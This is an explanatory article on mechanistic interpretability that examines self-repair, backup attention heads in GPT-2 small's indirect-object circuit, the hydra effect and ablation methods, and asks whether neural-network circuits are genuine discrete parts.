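# Self-repair and redundancy in neural networks, and whether circuits are real parts

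## Circuits, ablation and the claim that networks divide into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network turn an input into an output. In language models, which predict the next word or word fragment (token) of a text, researchers usually explain a behaviour by finding its circuit, a small set of connected parts that carries it out. The idea comes from work on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that these networks consist of meaningful features joined into circuits, that people can rigorously study and understand these circuits, and that similar ones form in different networks. They compared their proposals to early cell theory, one of whose three founding claims turned out to be badly wrong. They offered the proposals both as facts about networks and as advice on how to think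 about networks usefully.

Later findings give reason to doubt the claim in its factual sense. When researchers disable one part of a language model, other parts often change their output and make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Searches for the circuit behind a behaviour can also find several quite different ones. These findings might mean that circuits are not real parts of a network, or only that they are hard to isolate. Which interpretation is right depends largely on what the experiments measure and what could count as a part in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

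### The transformer as a sum

At each token position, a transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, called the embedding, and then passes through a stack of layers. A layer typically contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Each head and each MLP computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it.

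*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream is a channel that does no processing of its own. Later components "read" from it and "write" to it by addition. A component is anything that adds its output to the stream. It can be a whole attention layer, a single head or a single neuron, because a layer's output is the sum of what its heads or neurons produce.

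Two steps remain after the last layer. A normalisation step divides the vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's overall size, and a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the result into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, spell out what follows. If S stays fixed, both steps are linear, so the logit of a token t is also a sum. Leaving out a constant, it is

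logit(t) = (w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ) / S

where C₁ to Cₙ are the outputs of the components, counting the embedding as one of them, and w is the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to t. Each term is one component's own contribution to the score.

The formula gives each component's share of the logit on one run of the model. It doesn't show what the other shares would be if one component were missing, so it doesn't by itself divide the network into parts. S depends on the whole stream, so a change to one component rescales the contributions of all the others. More importantly, a head in the ninth layer computes its output from the sum of everything before it, so removing an earlier component can change what that head adds.

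A graph can record these dependencies. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) use heads, MLPs, an input and an output as nodes. When a component reads a sum of earlier outputs, they draw an edge to it from the source of each output. Since every component reads the whole stream, the graph is very dense, and each head receives edges from every component in every earlier layer. The graph for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads that researchers still use as a test case, has about 32,500 edges.

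*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Its example, which became the standard one, is the 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Olah and colleagues used features, meaning directions in the space of neuron activity, as the nodes, but much of the work on language models uses components such as attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* also defines a circuit's output as the logits that result when every node outside the circuit is switched off. What a circuit computes therefore depends on what it means to switch a node off.

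### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching off a component of a network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare it to the study of brain lesions. Ablation differs from a lesion in that the rest of the network still requires a vector in place of the component's output, so the experimenter has to supply one.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary because there is no reason zero should be a neutral value. Later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues suspected this, and their results with zero ablation were noisy.

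Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The information that remains therefore depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so a head's average output still carried the information that a name belonged in that position, but not that one of the names had occurred twice.

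Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The replacement is a vector the component really produces, but it carries information about a different text, and the result varies with the text chosen. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts.

These choices make a large difference to the results. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a replacement can do damage by deleting information the model needed, and also by "spoofing" later components with information that is misleading or clashes with what the rest of the model carries. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component, that replacement did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation,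 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. All four methods remove all the information the component carried about the input, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. On these figures, most of the "importance" that standard ablations assign to a typical component comes from the inserted replacement, not the lost information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and treat the three standard methods as uncontrolled doses of a single intervention.

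Activation patching is a more careful relative of resample ablation, in which the experimenter picks the other input to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The steps are:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
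3. See how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a large shift indicates a component that deals with the landmark. Components that detect that the text is English, or that it asks for a place, won't show up.

An experimenter can patch activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run and see what breaks, which tests whether a component is necessary, or patch normal activations into a corrupted run and see what recovers, which tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Their results differ when components are redundant. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, like the inputs to an OR gate. Breaking one changes nothing, so a search that breaks components one at a time misses both. Restoring either one brings the answer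 back, so a search that restores components one at a time finds both. If the task needs both heads together, only the breaking search finds them.

### Direct and total effect

A component can raise a logit by writing towards it, or by writing something that later components use. McGrath and colleagues separate these with definitions from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit after replacing the component's output and letting everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change after replacing the output but holding every other component at its original value. In practice, as *Successor Heads* (2023) describes, measuring the direct effect takes one substitution at the end of the model, which subtracts the head's output from the residual stream and adds the replacement. If the replacement is zero and S is held fixed, the logit falls by exactly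 the component's own term in the sum above, and that term is commonly called the component's direct effect.

In an invented model with three components, A comes before B and C, and S stays fixed. The table shows what each one adds to the logit of the correct token.

| | A | B | C | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | |
| A set to zero, B and C held | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
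| A set to zero, B needed A's output | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| A set to zero, B and C compensate | 0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

A's direct effect is 2.0 in every case. Its total effect is the change once B and C are free to respond. In the third row, the damage spreads and the total effect is larger than the direct one. McGrath and colleagues expected this, since ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later components. In the last row, B adds more than before and C subtracts less, and this self-repair recovers half of the loss.

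### Four claims in one

Discrete decomposition is one name for the view that a network divides into separable parts, each with its own function, which together explain its behaviour. The view combines at least four claims, and evidence against one does not necessarily count against the others.

One claim is that a function has a location, meaning that a limited set of components carries it out and the rest hardly matter. An experimenter can test this by ablating everything outside the set. The 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified make up 1.1% of all pairings of a head with a token position, and they do most of the task.

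Another is independence, meaning that one can remove a part without the others changing what they do. Ablation leaves the weights alone, so strictly speaking every component still computes the same function of its input. But independence fails if B starts doing A's job when A is removed. It doesn't fail if B just stops working because it lacks A's output, as a gear stops when the gear driving it is gone. When B compensates for A, the total effect of ablating A is smaller than A's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that this makes it hard to rank components, because a component with a high direct effect whose loss is perfectly repaired could be considered either irrelevant or important but compensated for.

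Parts should also compose, meaning that someone who knows what each part does alone should be able to predict what they do together. Elhage and colleagues showed how this could work in the simplest case, a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs. They expanded the model into a sum of paths from input to output and claimed that one can reason about each path separately and add up the results. They acknowledged much less success with MLP layers, which ordinary transformers have. A direct test of composition is to ablate two parts together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. The OR-gate heads fail this test badly, because ablating either one alone does no damage, while ablating both eliminates the behavior entirely.

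The last claim is uniqueness, that only one such division fits. Chen and colleagues argue that the field assumes a closely related claim without saying so. They call it the functional anisotropy hypothesis, which holds that a function sits in one mechanism, or nearly one, that is privileged over the alternatives. Some benchmarks score a method by how well it recovers a circuit known in advance, and others reward the smallest circuit that does the task. Both make most sense if there is one right answer. But not every circuit researcher assumes this. Heimersheim and Nanda say that circuit studies typically don't claim to have found even the smallest adequate circuit.

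### The classical picture of the mind

Much of this is familiar from older debates about the mind. Philosophers of science call an account mechanistic if it explains a phenomenon by a system's parts, what each part does and how they are organised. Millière and Buckner place circuit research in that tradition and say it aims to explain networks in terms of features and "program-like circuits". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares this research to the search in cognitive science for the algorithm that lies between a brain's biochemistry and its observable behaviour.

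Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the classical statement of this idea for minds in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that classical and connectionist theories (those that model the mind as a neural network) both accept mental representations, but that only classical theories give them combinatorial structure, so that complex representations are built from simpler ones as sentences are from words. Explanations based on circuits have a similar form, in which stable parts have fixed roles and the whole follows from the parts and their arrangement. But circuits are not symbols, and a network could have tidy circuits without any language of thought.

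The effects of damage were already part of that dispute. Connectionists had found that a network's performance declined gradually as they disabled more of its units, and *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* lists resistance to damage among the "lures" that drew people to connectionism.

### The argument from redundancy

Set out in steps, the case against discrete decomposition runs as follows.

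1. If a network divides into discrete functional parts, then disabling the part that carries out a function removes the function and leaves the other parts doing what they did before.
2. When researchers disable components that carry out a function in a language model, much of the function often survives, because other components take it over or stop opposing it.
3. If a network divides into discrete functional parts, then only one set of components accounts for each function.
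4. For some functions, researchers can find several sets of components, with little overlap, that each account for the function.
5. So language models do not divide into discrete functional parts, and a circuit is at best a useful idealization.

Steps 1 and 2 are an argument against independence, and steps 3 and 4 are a separate argument against uniqueness. Either argument would be enough to reject discrete decomposition as a combined claim, but neither shows that functions have no location. The remark about idealization in step 5 requires the further premise that anything short of a discrete part is not a real part.

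## Backup heads in the indirect object identification circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found the first well-documented case of self-repair while trying to explain how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They made test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

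A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 heads in their circuit do roughly this.

### From the repeated name to the answer

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at each earlier position, and attends most to the positions whose keys match best. It then sums the value vectors from these positions, weighted by attention, transforms the sum and adds the result to the residual stream.

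In the example, the model detects the repetition at the second "John" in two ways. Duplicate token heads attend from there directly to the first "John". Induction heads rely on previous token heads, which have already recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John". The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went" because it follows an earlier "John". Both routes leave a signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where.

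Next, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last word of the prompt, "to". They put about half of their attention on the second "John" and move its signal to the last word. The signal enters the queries of the name mover heads and steers their attention away from John.

The name mover heads, also acting at "to", therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name mover heads attend in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to, an effect now known as copy suppression.

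| Class | Heads | Layers (from 0) | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | "to" | "Mary" |
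| Backup name mover | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | "to" | varies |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This technique replaces a head's output with the same head's output on a sentence that has three unrelated names, but only along the route from that head to a chosen target. All other attention heads on the route keep their original outputs. They found the name movers by targeting the logits, then the S-inhibition heads by targeting the name movers' queries, and so on back to the early layers. The route may pass through MLPs, so a "direct effect" in this work is slightly broader than the one McGrath and colleagues define.

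There is good evidence for the middle of this chain. Wang and colleagues overwrote the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, some with the positions of the names swapped, some with different names, and some with both changes. The results nearly fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

P is 1 when the signal about John's position is original and −1 when it is inverted. T is coded the same way for the signal about which name is repeated, but is 0 for a random name. With both signals inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary. At least at this point in the circuit, two identifiable signals combine predictably.

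The account also predicts that repeating Mary's name should cause errors, because it holds that the model picks the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not increase the error rate. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit.

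### Removing the name movers

Most classes contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues worried that they had missed some of these heads. To check, they knocked out all three name movers at once, using mean ablation. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on the answer.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout and saw a somewhat larger but still modest fall of 0.28 from 2.57. When they removed the name movers and the backup heads together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, the pattern expected of an OR gate.

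Wang and colleagues ran path patching again on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer before were now its main contributors, which accounted for part of the recovery. The model also recovered because the two negative name movers opposed the answer less, and one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), had begun to support it.

The backup heads come from this second search. Wang and colleagues took the heads that now influenced the answer, excluded those already in the circuit, and kept the eight with an effect above 2%. They describe the choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

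Four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers before the knockout, so only these four look like spare copies of the heads they replace. Of the other four, two attended equally to Mary and John and copied both names, one favoured the first "John", and one attended to the second "John".

Knocking out the name movers can't change the output of two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7. Both are in the same layer as the earliest name movers, and a head receives input only from earlier layers. Ahmad and colleagues left both heads out of their tests of this circuit for this reason. Later MLPs and the final normalisation may still process the two heads' output differently after the knockout. The label "backup" covers some heads that change their output after the knockout and some that were making the same contribution all along.

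Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The knockout also raised the problem that, if a model can do a task in two ways, a researcher who finds only one may believe the circuit is a complete explanation. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, all based on a score F. For a circuit C, F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside the circuit is knocked out. F(M) is the score of the whole model.

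The first criterion is faithfulness, which asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

For the 26 heads, the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56. This is a gap between averages, so errors in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel out. Wang and colleagues also measured it with every MLP still running, because they never intervened on MLPs when they tested the circuit. In a separate experiment, they found that the model can still do the task after losing any single MLP except the first, but that removing all the MLPs after the first drives the logit difference to −1.1. The MLPs clearly matter, but here too, removing them one at a time doesn't show how much.

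Wang and colleagues describe a toy model to show that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. The model contains two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂. Each can do the task alone, and an OR operation combines their results. C₁ alone performs as well as the whole model, so it is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of the mechanism.

Removing the same set of parts, K, from both the proposed circuit and the model reveals the omission. C∖K means "C without K".

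| Proposed circuit C | Removed parts K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C₁ | C₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ and C₂ | C₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing C₁ leaves the first proposal with nothing, while the model still has C₂ and carries on. This gives the second criterion, completeness:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C.

Adding every head in the model would satisfy both criteria, so the third, minimality, asks whether each part is needed. For every part v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other parts in the circuit for which

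|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The set K accounts for redundancy. In the toy model, removing one part of C₁ from the full circuit doesn't change the score, because C₂ still works. If K is C₂, and is removed first, removing that part lowers the score from 1 to 0, which shows that the part contributes.

### How the circuit did

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. When they removed random subsets or whole classes, such as all the name movers, the circuit and the model lost similar amounts of performance. They then searched for the worst case by building a subset one head at a time, each time adding the head from a random handful that most increased the gap between the circuit and the model.

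This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. One of the sets consists of a name mover, both negative name movers, an S-inhibition head, an induction head and a previous token head. Because the sets mix classes of heads, Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what the circuit was missing. But a gap that large means the circuit predicts the model's behavior very poorly under some kinds of damage.

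Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with no backup heads, no negative name movers and fewer of the early heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Someone who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to add the backup heads and might have preferred the circuit without them. Removing heads at random or class by class showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. Yet the worst-case search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so including the backup heads fixed only the failures that Wang and colleagues knew to look for. The smaller circuit's ability to match the model's score is also an early sign that this task has alternative circuits.

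All 26 heads passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which required an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but some barely passed. The backup heads' effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.42, and the weakest two reached 0.04 only after all the name movers and negative name movers had been removed. Removing one S-inhibition head, with the other three already gone, had an effect of between 0.19 and 0.77. A single backup head has little effect, and the compensation depends on several acting together.

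### Is "backup" a property of the head or of the task?

Backup heads may do more than replace heads that fail, which is the role their name suggests. All of the evidence for that role came from one family of sentences, and Wang and colleagues had already found that most of the name movers and backup heads were also active on repeated sequences of random tokens, where they affected the next-token prediction.

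Rushing and Nanda later ran the model on more general text and found cases in which the backup heads move names with nothing ablated. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads also began moving names. They suggest that both groups respond to the same cue in the stream, which signals that a name needs moving. In IOI sentences, the name movers come first and may cancel the cue after acting. Ablating them would leave the cue in place, and later heads would respond to it.

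The finding about ordinary text is more secure than this explanation. Rushing and Nanda don't say how common the instances they report are, but a few are enough to show that these heads also work in the intact model. The transplant is harder to interpret because it amounts to zero-ablating every component between the two groups of heads. Rushing and Nanda also note that previous token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, so a shared cue can't be how every task works. Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that most of the later heads they tested already push against the name movers in the intact model, and that the ablation merely ends this opposition.

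Evidence from a method without ablation supports the broader role of the backup heads. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used the weights to work out which token each head would promote if it attended to a given name. They counted a head as a name copier if that token was the name itself for at least 15% of the names they tried. All three name movers qualified, as did 21 other heads, including six of the eight backup heads.

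Whether such a head copies a name depends on the text. Based on its weights, head 8.11, which is not in the IOI circuit, should copy 88% of names, but it copied 23% after the words "This is a document about". It copied 92% in a prompt that listed names next to copies of themselves. A head that can copy names can therefore appear inactive on any one task.

If about two dozen heads can copy names and the context determines which of them do, then in 2022 Wang and colleagues disabled only the three members of GPT-2 small's name-moving part that are most active on one kind of sentence. The fact that the model could still do the task is then good evidence that those three heads are not a discrete part, but much weaker evidence that no larger part exists. The larger part would be hard to separate from the rest of the network, however. Elhelo and Geva found that each of the name movers and negative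 name movers also implements many relations unrelated to copying names.

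## Measuring the hydra effect

The backup heads appeared in one small model processing one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues later found similar behaviour in a model more than fifty times larger, while trying to automate ablation studies. Two ways of measuring a layer's importance gave conflicting results, and they traced the conflict to later layers that compensated for the ablation.

The two measures were direct effect and total effect. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer's output should impair the later layers that use it and leave the others unchanged.

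### Whole layers and factual prompts

The model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and was designed and trained like Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should end in "baseball". McGrath and colleagues measured both effects of each attention layer and each MLP on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest. They first subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, because raising all logits equally doesn't change the model's prediction.

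They used resample ablation on all the heads of each attention layer together. Results varied widely from one replacement to the next, but the ablated layer's direct effect averaged close to zero over 15 replacements, as it should if the ablation works.

For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, the reverse of what McGrath and colleagues expected. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers, so ranking layers by one would give quite a different list from ranking them by the other.

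To find out why, they compared each layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. The effects of the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues named the growth of the later attention layer the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They concede in a footnote that the myth fits only loosely, because sometimes only one head grows and the model still loses something on average.

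DeepMind trained this model without dropout or any similar method, so McGrath and colleagues consider Wang and colleagues' guess about dropout disproved. Their result shows only that a network can develop compensation without dropout, which could still add to compensation in models trained with it.

### Two ways for a total effect to vanish

A pair of toy models shows how a component can have a large direct effect and no total effect. In both, x takes its value from the input u, and a later component f adds to it:

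y = x + f(x, u)

In the erasure model, f = −x. In the self-repair model, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and u otherwise.

| Toy model | x | f | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | u | −u | 0 |
| Erasure, x set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | u | 0 | u |
| Self-repair, x set to zero | 0 | u | u |

In both models, x has a direct effect of u, and removing x leaves the output unchanged. With erasure, f always cancelled x's direct effect, so x never made any difference to the output. The ablation result is therefore accurate, and the direct effect is misleading. With self-repair, x produced the entire output in the intact model, but the ablation result doesn't show this. Later researchers, including Rushing and Nanda, use "self-repair" for the compensation in both cases.

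Real layers can do some of each, so McGrath and colleagues added up all the responses. The compensatory effect (CE) of ablating layer m is

CE(m) = Σ [DE(l) after ablation − DE(l) before]

where DE is the direct effect and the sum runs over every attention layer and MLP l that comes after the ablated one. If the normalisation factor S stays fixed and the replacement contributes nothing, the logit changes by CE(m) − DE(m). In the earlier invented example with components A, B and C, B rose from 0.5 to 1.2 and C from −0.5 to −0.2. The compensatory effect was therefore 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, half of A's direct effect of 2.0.

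The sum doesn't distinguish takeover from fading erasure, since f rises by u in both toy models. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the responding component opposed the answer before the ablation, as C did.

### What came back

For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues plotted the compensatory effect against the direct effect on all 1,209 prompts and fitted a straight line. The slope measures how much of each lost logit the compensation restores, and the share of variance explained measures how predictable the compensation is.

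Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they mostly supply information to later layers. This method therefore has very little to measure there. The last layers had only direct effects, because few layers remain to respond to them. Compensation was strong in the middle layers, where McGrath and colleagues estimated it at about 70% of the lost logit. The slope was below one at every layer after the thirteenth, so repair was incomplete.

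Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the fitted line explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the response to ablating that layer came from MLPs that erased less than they had before. Little of it was the hydra effect proper, in which one attention layer does more when another is lost. Changes in attention played a considerably larger part in earlier layers.

This matters for the argument from redundancy because its second step does not distinguish components that take over a function from components that stop opposing it. Only those that take over look like spare parts. MLPs that stop opposing the function still count against independence, since their contribution changes, but they suggest that the network's parts constantly adjust to each other, not that it keeps replacements in reserve.

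Layer 18 may also have supplied information that later layers needed for something other than the logit, and the experiment doesn't show whether layer 20 restored that information. McGrath and colleagues note that experimenters would have to ablate several layers at once to find out.

### Single heads on ordinary text

An entire attention layer is a lot to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of the text a model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary text. They tested GPT-2, Meta's Llama-7B, and Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data. For the smaller models, they used a million tokens of The Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They recorded the logit of the token that came next in the text, whether or not the model had ranked it first.

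They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. They replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with its sign reversed.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The other rows below apply the same formula to invented outcomes for the same head.

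| Change in logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the model does better without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Breakage: later components do worse as well |

Breakage is the outcome that McGrath and colleagues had originally expected everywhere. Rushing and Nanda set it aside and did not study it.

Most heads write strongly towards the correct token on only a few tokens, so averages over all text mostly reflect cases where the head has little direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore also measured repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In all the model families, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, though the amount varied widely. Some of these heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or MLP could respond, so the final normalisation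 must have produced that repair.

Repair was partial on average, but it varied greatly between heads and tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted individual tokens for four heads in Pythia-410M. Two appeared to be repaired on average, though the amount varied enormously from token to token. For the other two, the head's direct effect hardly predicted the change in the logit. One of these had substantial direct effects, which suggests nearly complete repair. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, and the model's prediction improved.

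Because of this spread, the repair of single heads can't be summarized by one figure like the 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported for whole layers. Dividing the repair by the direct effect gives absurdly large values when the direct effect is small, and Rushing and Nanda say that a rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" is false. They had suspected that the results for whole layers were irregular because too much was removed at once, but the results were no more regular when they removed single heads.

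Still, they are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits. A circuit search only has to separate the few important components from the many unimportant ones, and the important ones stand out so clearly that partial repair rarely hides them. This argument is reasonable for the average head on ordinary text, but less reassuring for heads that the network repairs almost completely, or for borderline components, where differences in repair can determine whether a researcher includes them.

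Rushing and Nanda's remark that previous token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired is based on informal observation. Their measure is also poorly suited to testing it, because it covers only direct effects on the logit. A previous token head works by providing information for other heads to use, so if another head took over that role, the measure would not identify it.

Gong and colleagues later tested for repair after removing several types of head, including induction heads. They froze each remaining head at its output in the intact model, so it couldn't respond to the removal, and measured how much more performance the model lost. Their predictions of which heads would compensate matched these results slightly better than chance, with a mean rank correlation of 0.12 over twelve tests. This is weak evidence of some repair beyond name-moving, and it doesn't establish how large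 that repair is.

### Newer and larger models

Few researchers have measured how much newer or larger models repair themselves, and the main study of model size stops at 12 billion parameters. In that study, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name, the counterparts of GPT-2 small's name movers. Because removing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in each model, they set the damage so that every model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution.

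The score is again the logit difference between the two names, so a negative fall is an improvement. For the last column, Gupta and colleagues also froze the heads whose responses had helped the score most.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in score | Share restored | Fall with backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
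| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

The three smaller models made up for all of the damage or more, and the two largest for about a third. Most of the drop occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. With only one trained model at each size, it's hard to say whether size itself causes that drop or whether these particular models happen to differ. In a cruder comparison, Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from each model, and repair fell from about 80% in the smallest to 29% in the largest.

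They also split the repair into three sources: copy suppression heads that oppose the answer less, changes in all other heads and MLPs, and the final normalisation. Even models with similar total repair could get it from different sources. In the 410-million-parameter model, weaker copy suppression supplied 0.58 logits and the other attention heads 0.17. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the other attention heads supplied 1.11 logits, and copy suppression became very slightly stronger.

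In the largest model, the responses of the other attention heads added up to only 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues froze 34 of these heads, the score fell by a further 0.30. They suggest that many heads respond in opposite directions and largely cancel out, but they have not tested this. If they are right, an ablation in a large model can appear to remove one independent part even though dozens of others adjust to it.

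Gong and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small show a mismatch in the other direction. After they removed the name movers, the backup heads' direct contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, but freezing those heads lowered the model's score by only 0.57. The compensatory effect shows which components changed, but an experimenter has to prevent those changes to learn how much the model depends on them.

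Gupta and colleagues also found compensation when they damaged heads without removing them. They used a deliberately poor method to round the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model to 4-bit precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the score fell by only 0.54. With better rounding and milder damage, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in OPT, another family of open models. The trend with size appears in two model families and under two kinds of damage, but only on a single task.

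The one-third repair in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model is not comparable to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found at a similar size. The Pythia experiment removed selected heads and measured a choice between two names, while McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and measured a single logit on factual prompts.

Other recent work reports the effect in more settings but does not establish how large it is. Ahmad and colleagues studied compensation in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how selected neurons and other directions respond to a changing signal, but not what share of a loss the model recovers. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) examines individual attention scores, which govern how much a head attends to each position. Removing the two largest scores together often did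 more damage than the sum of removing each separately. This happened in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports similar compensation in an image model that is only partly a transformer.

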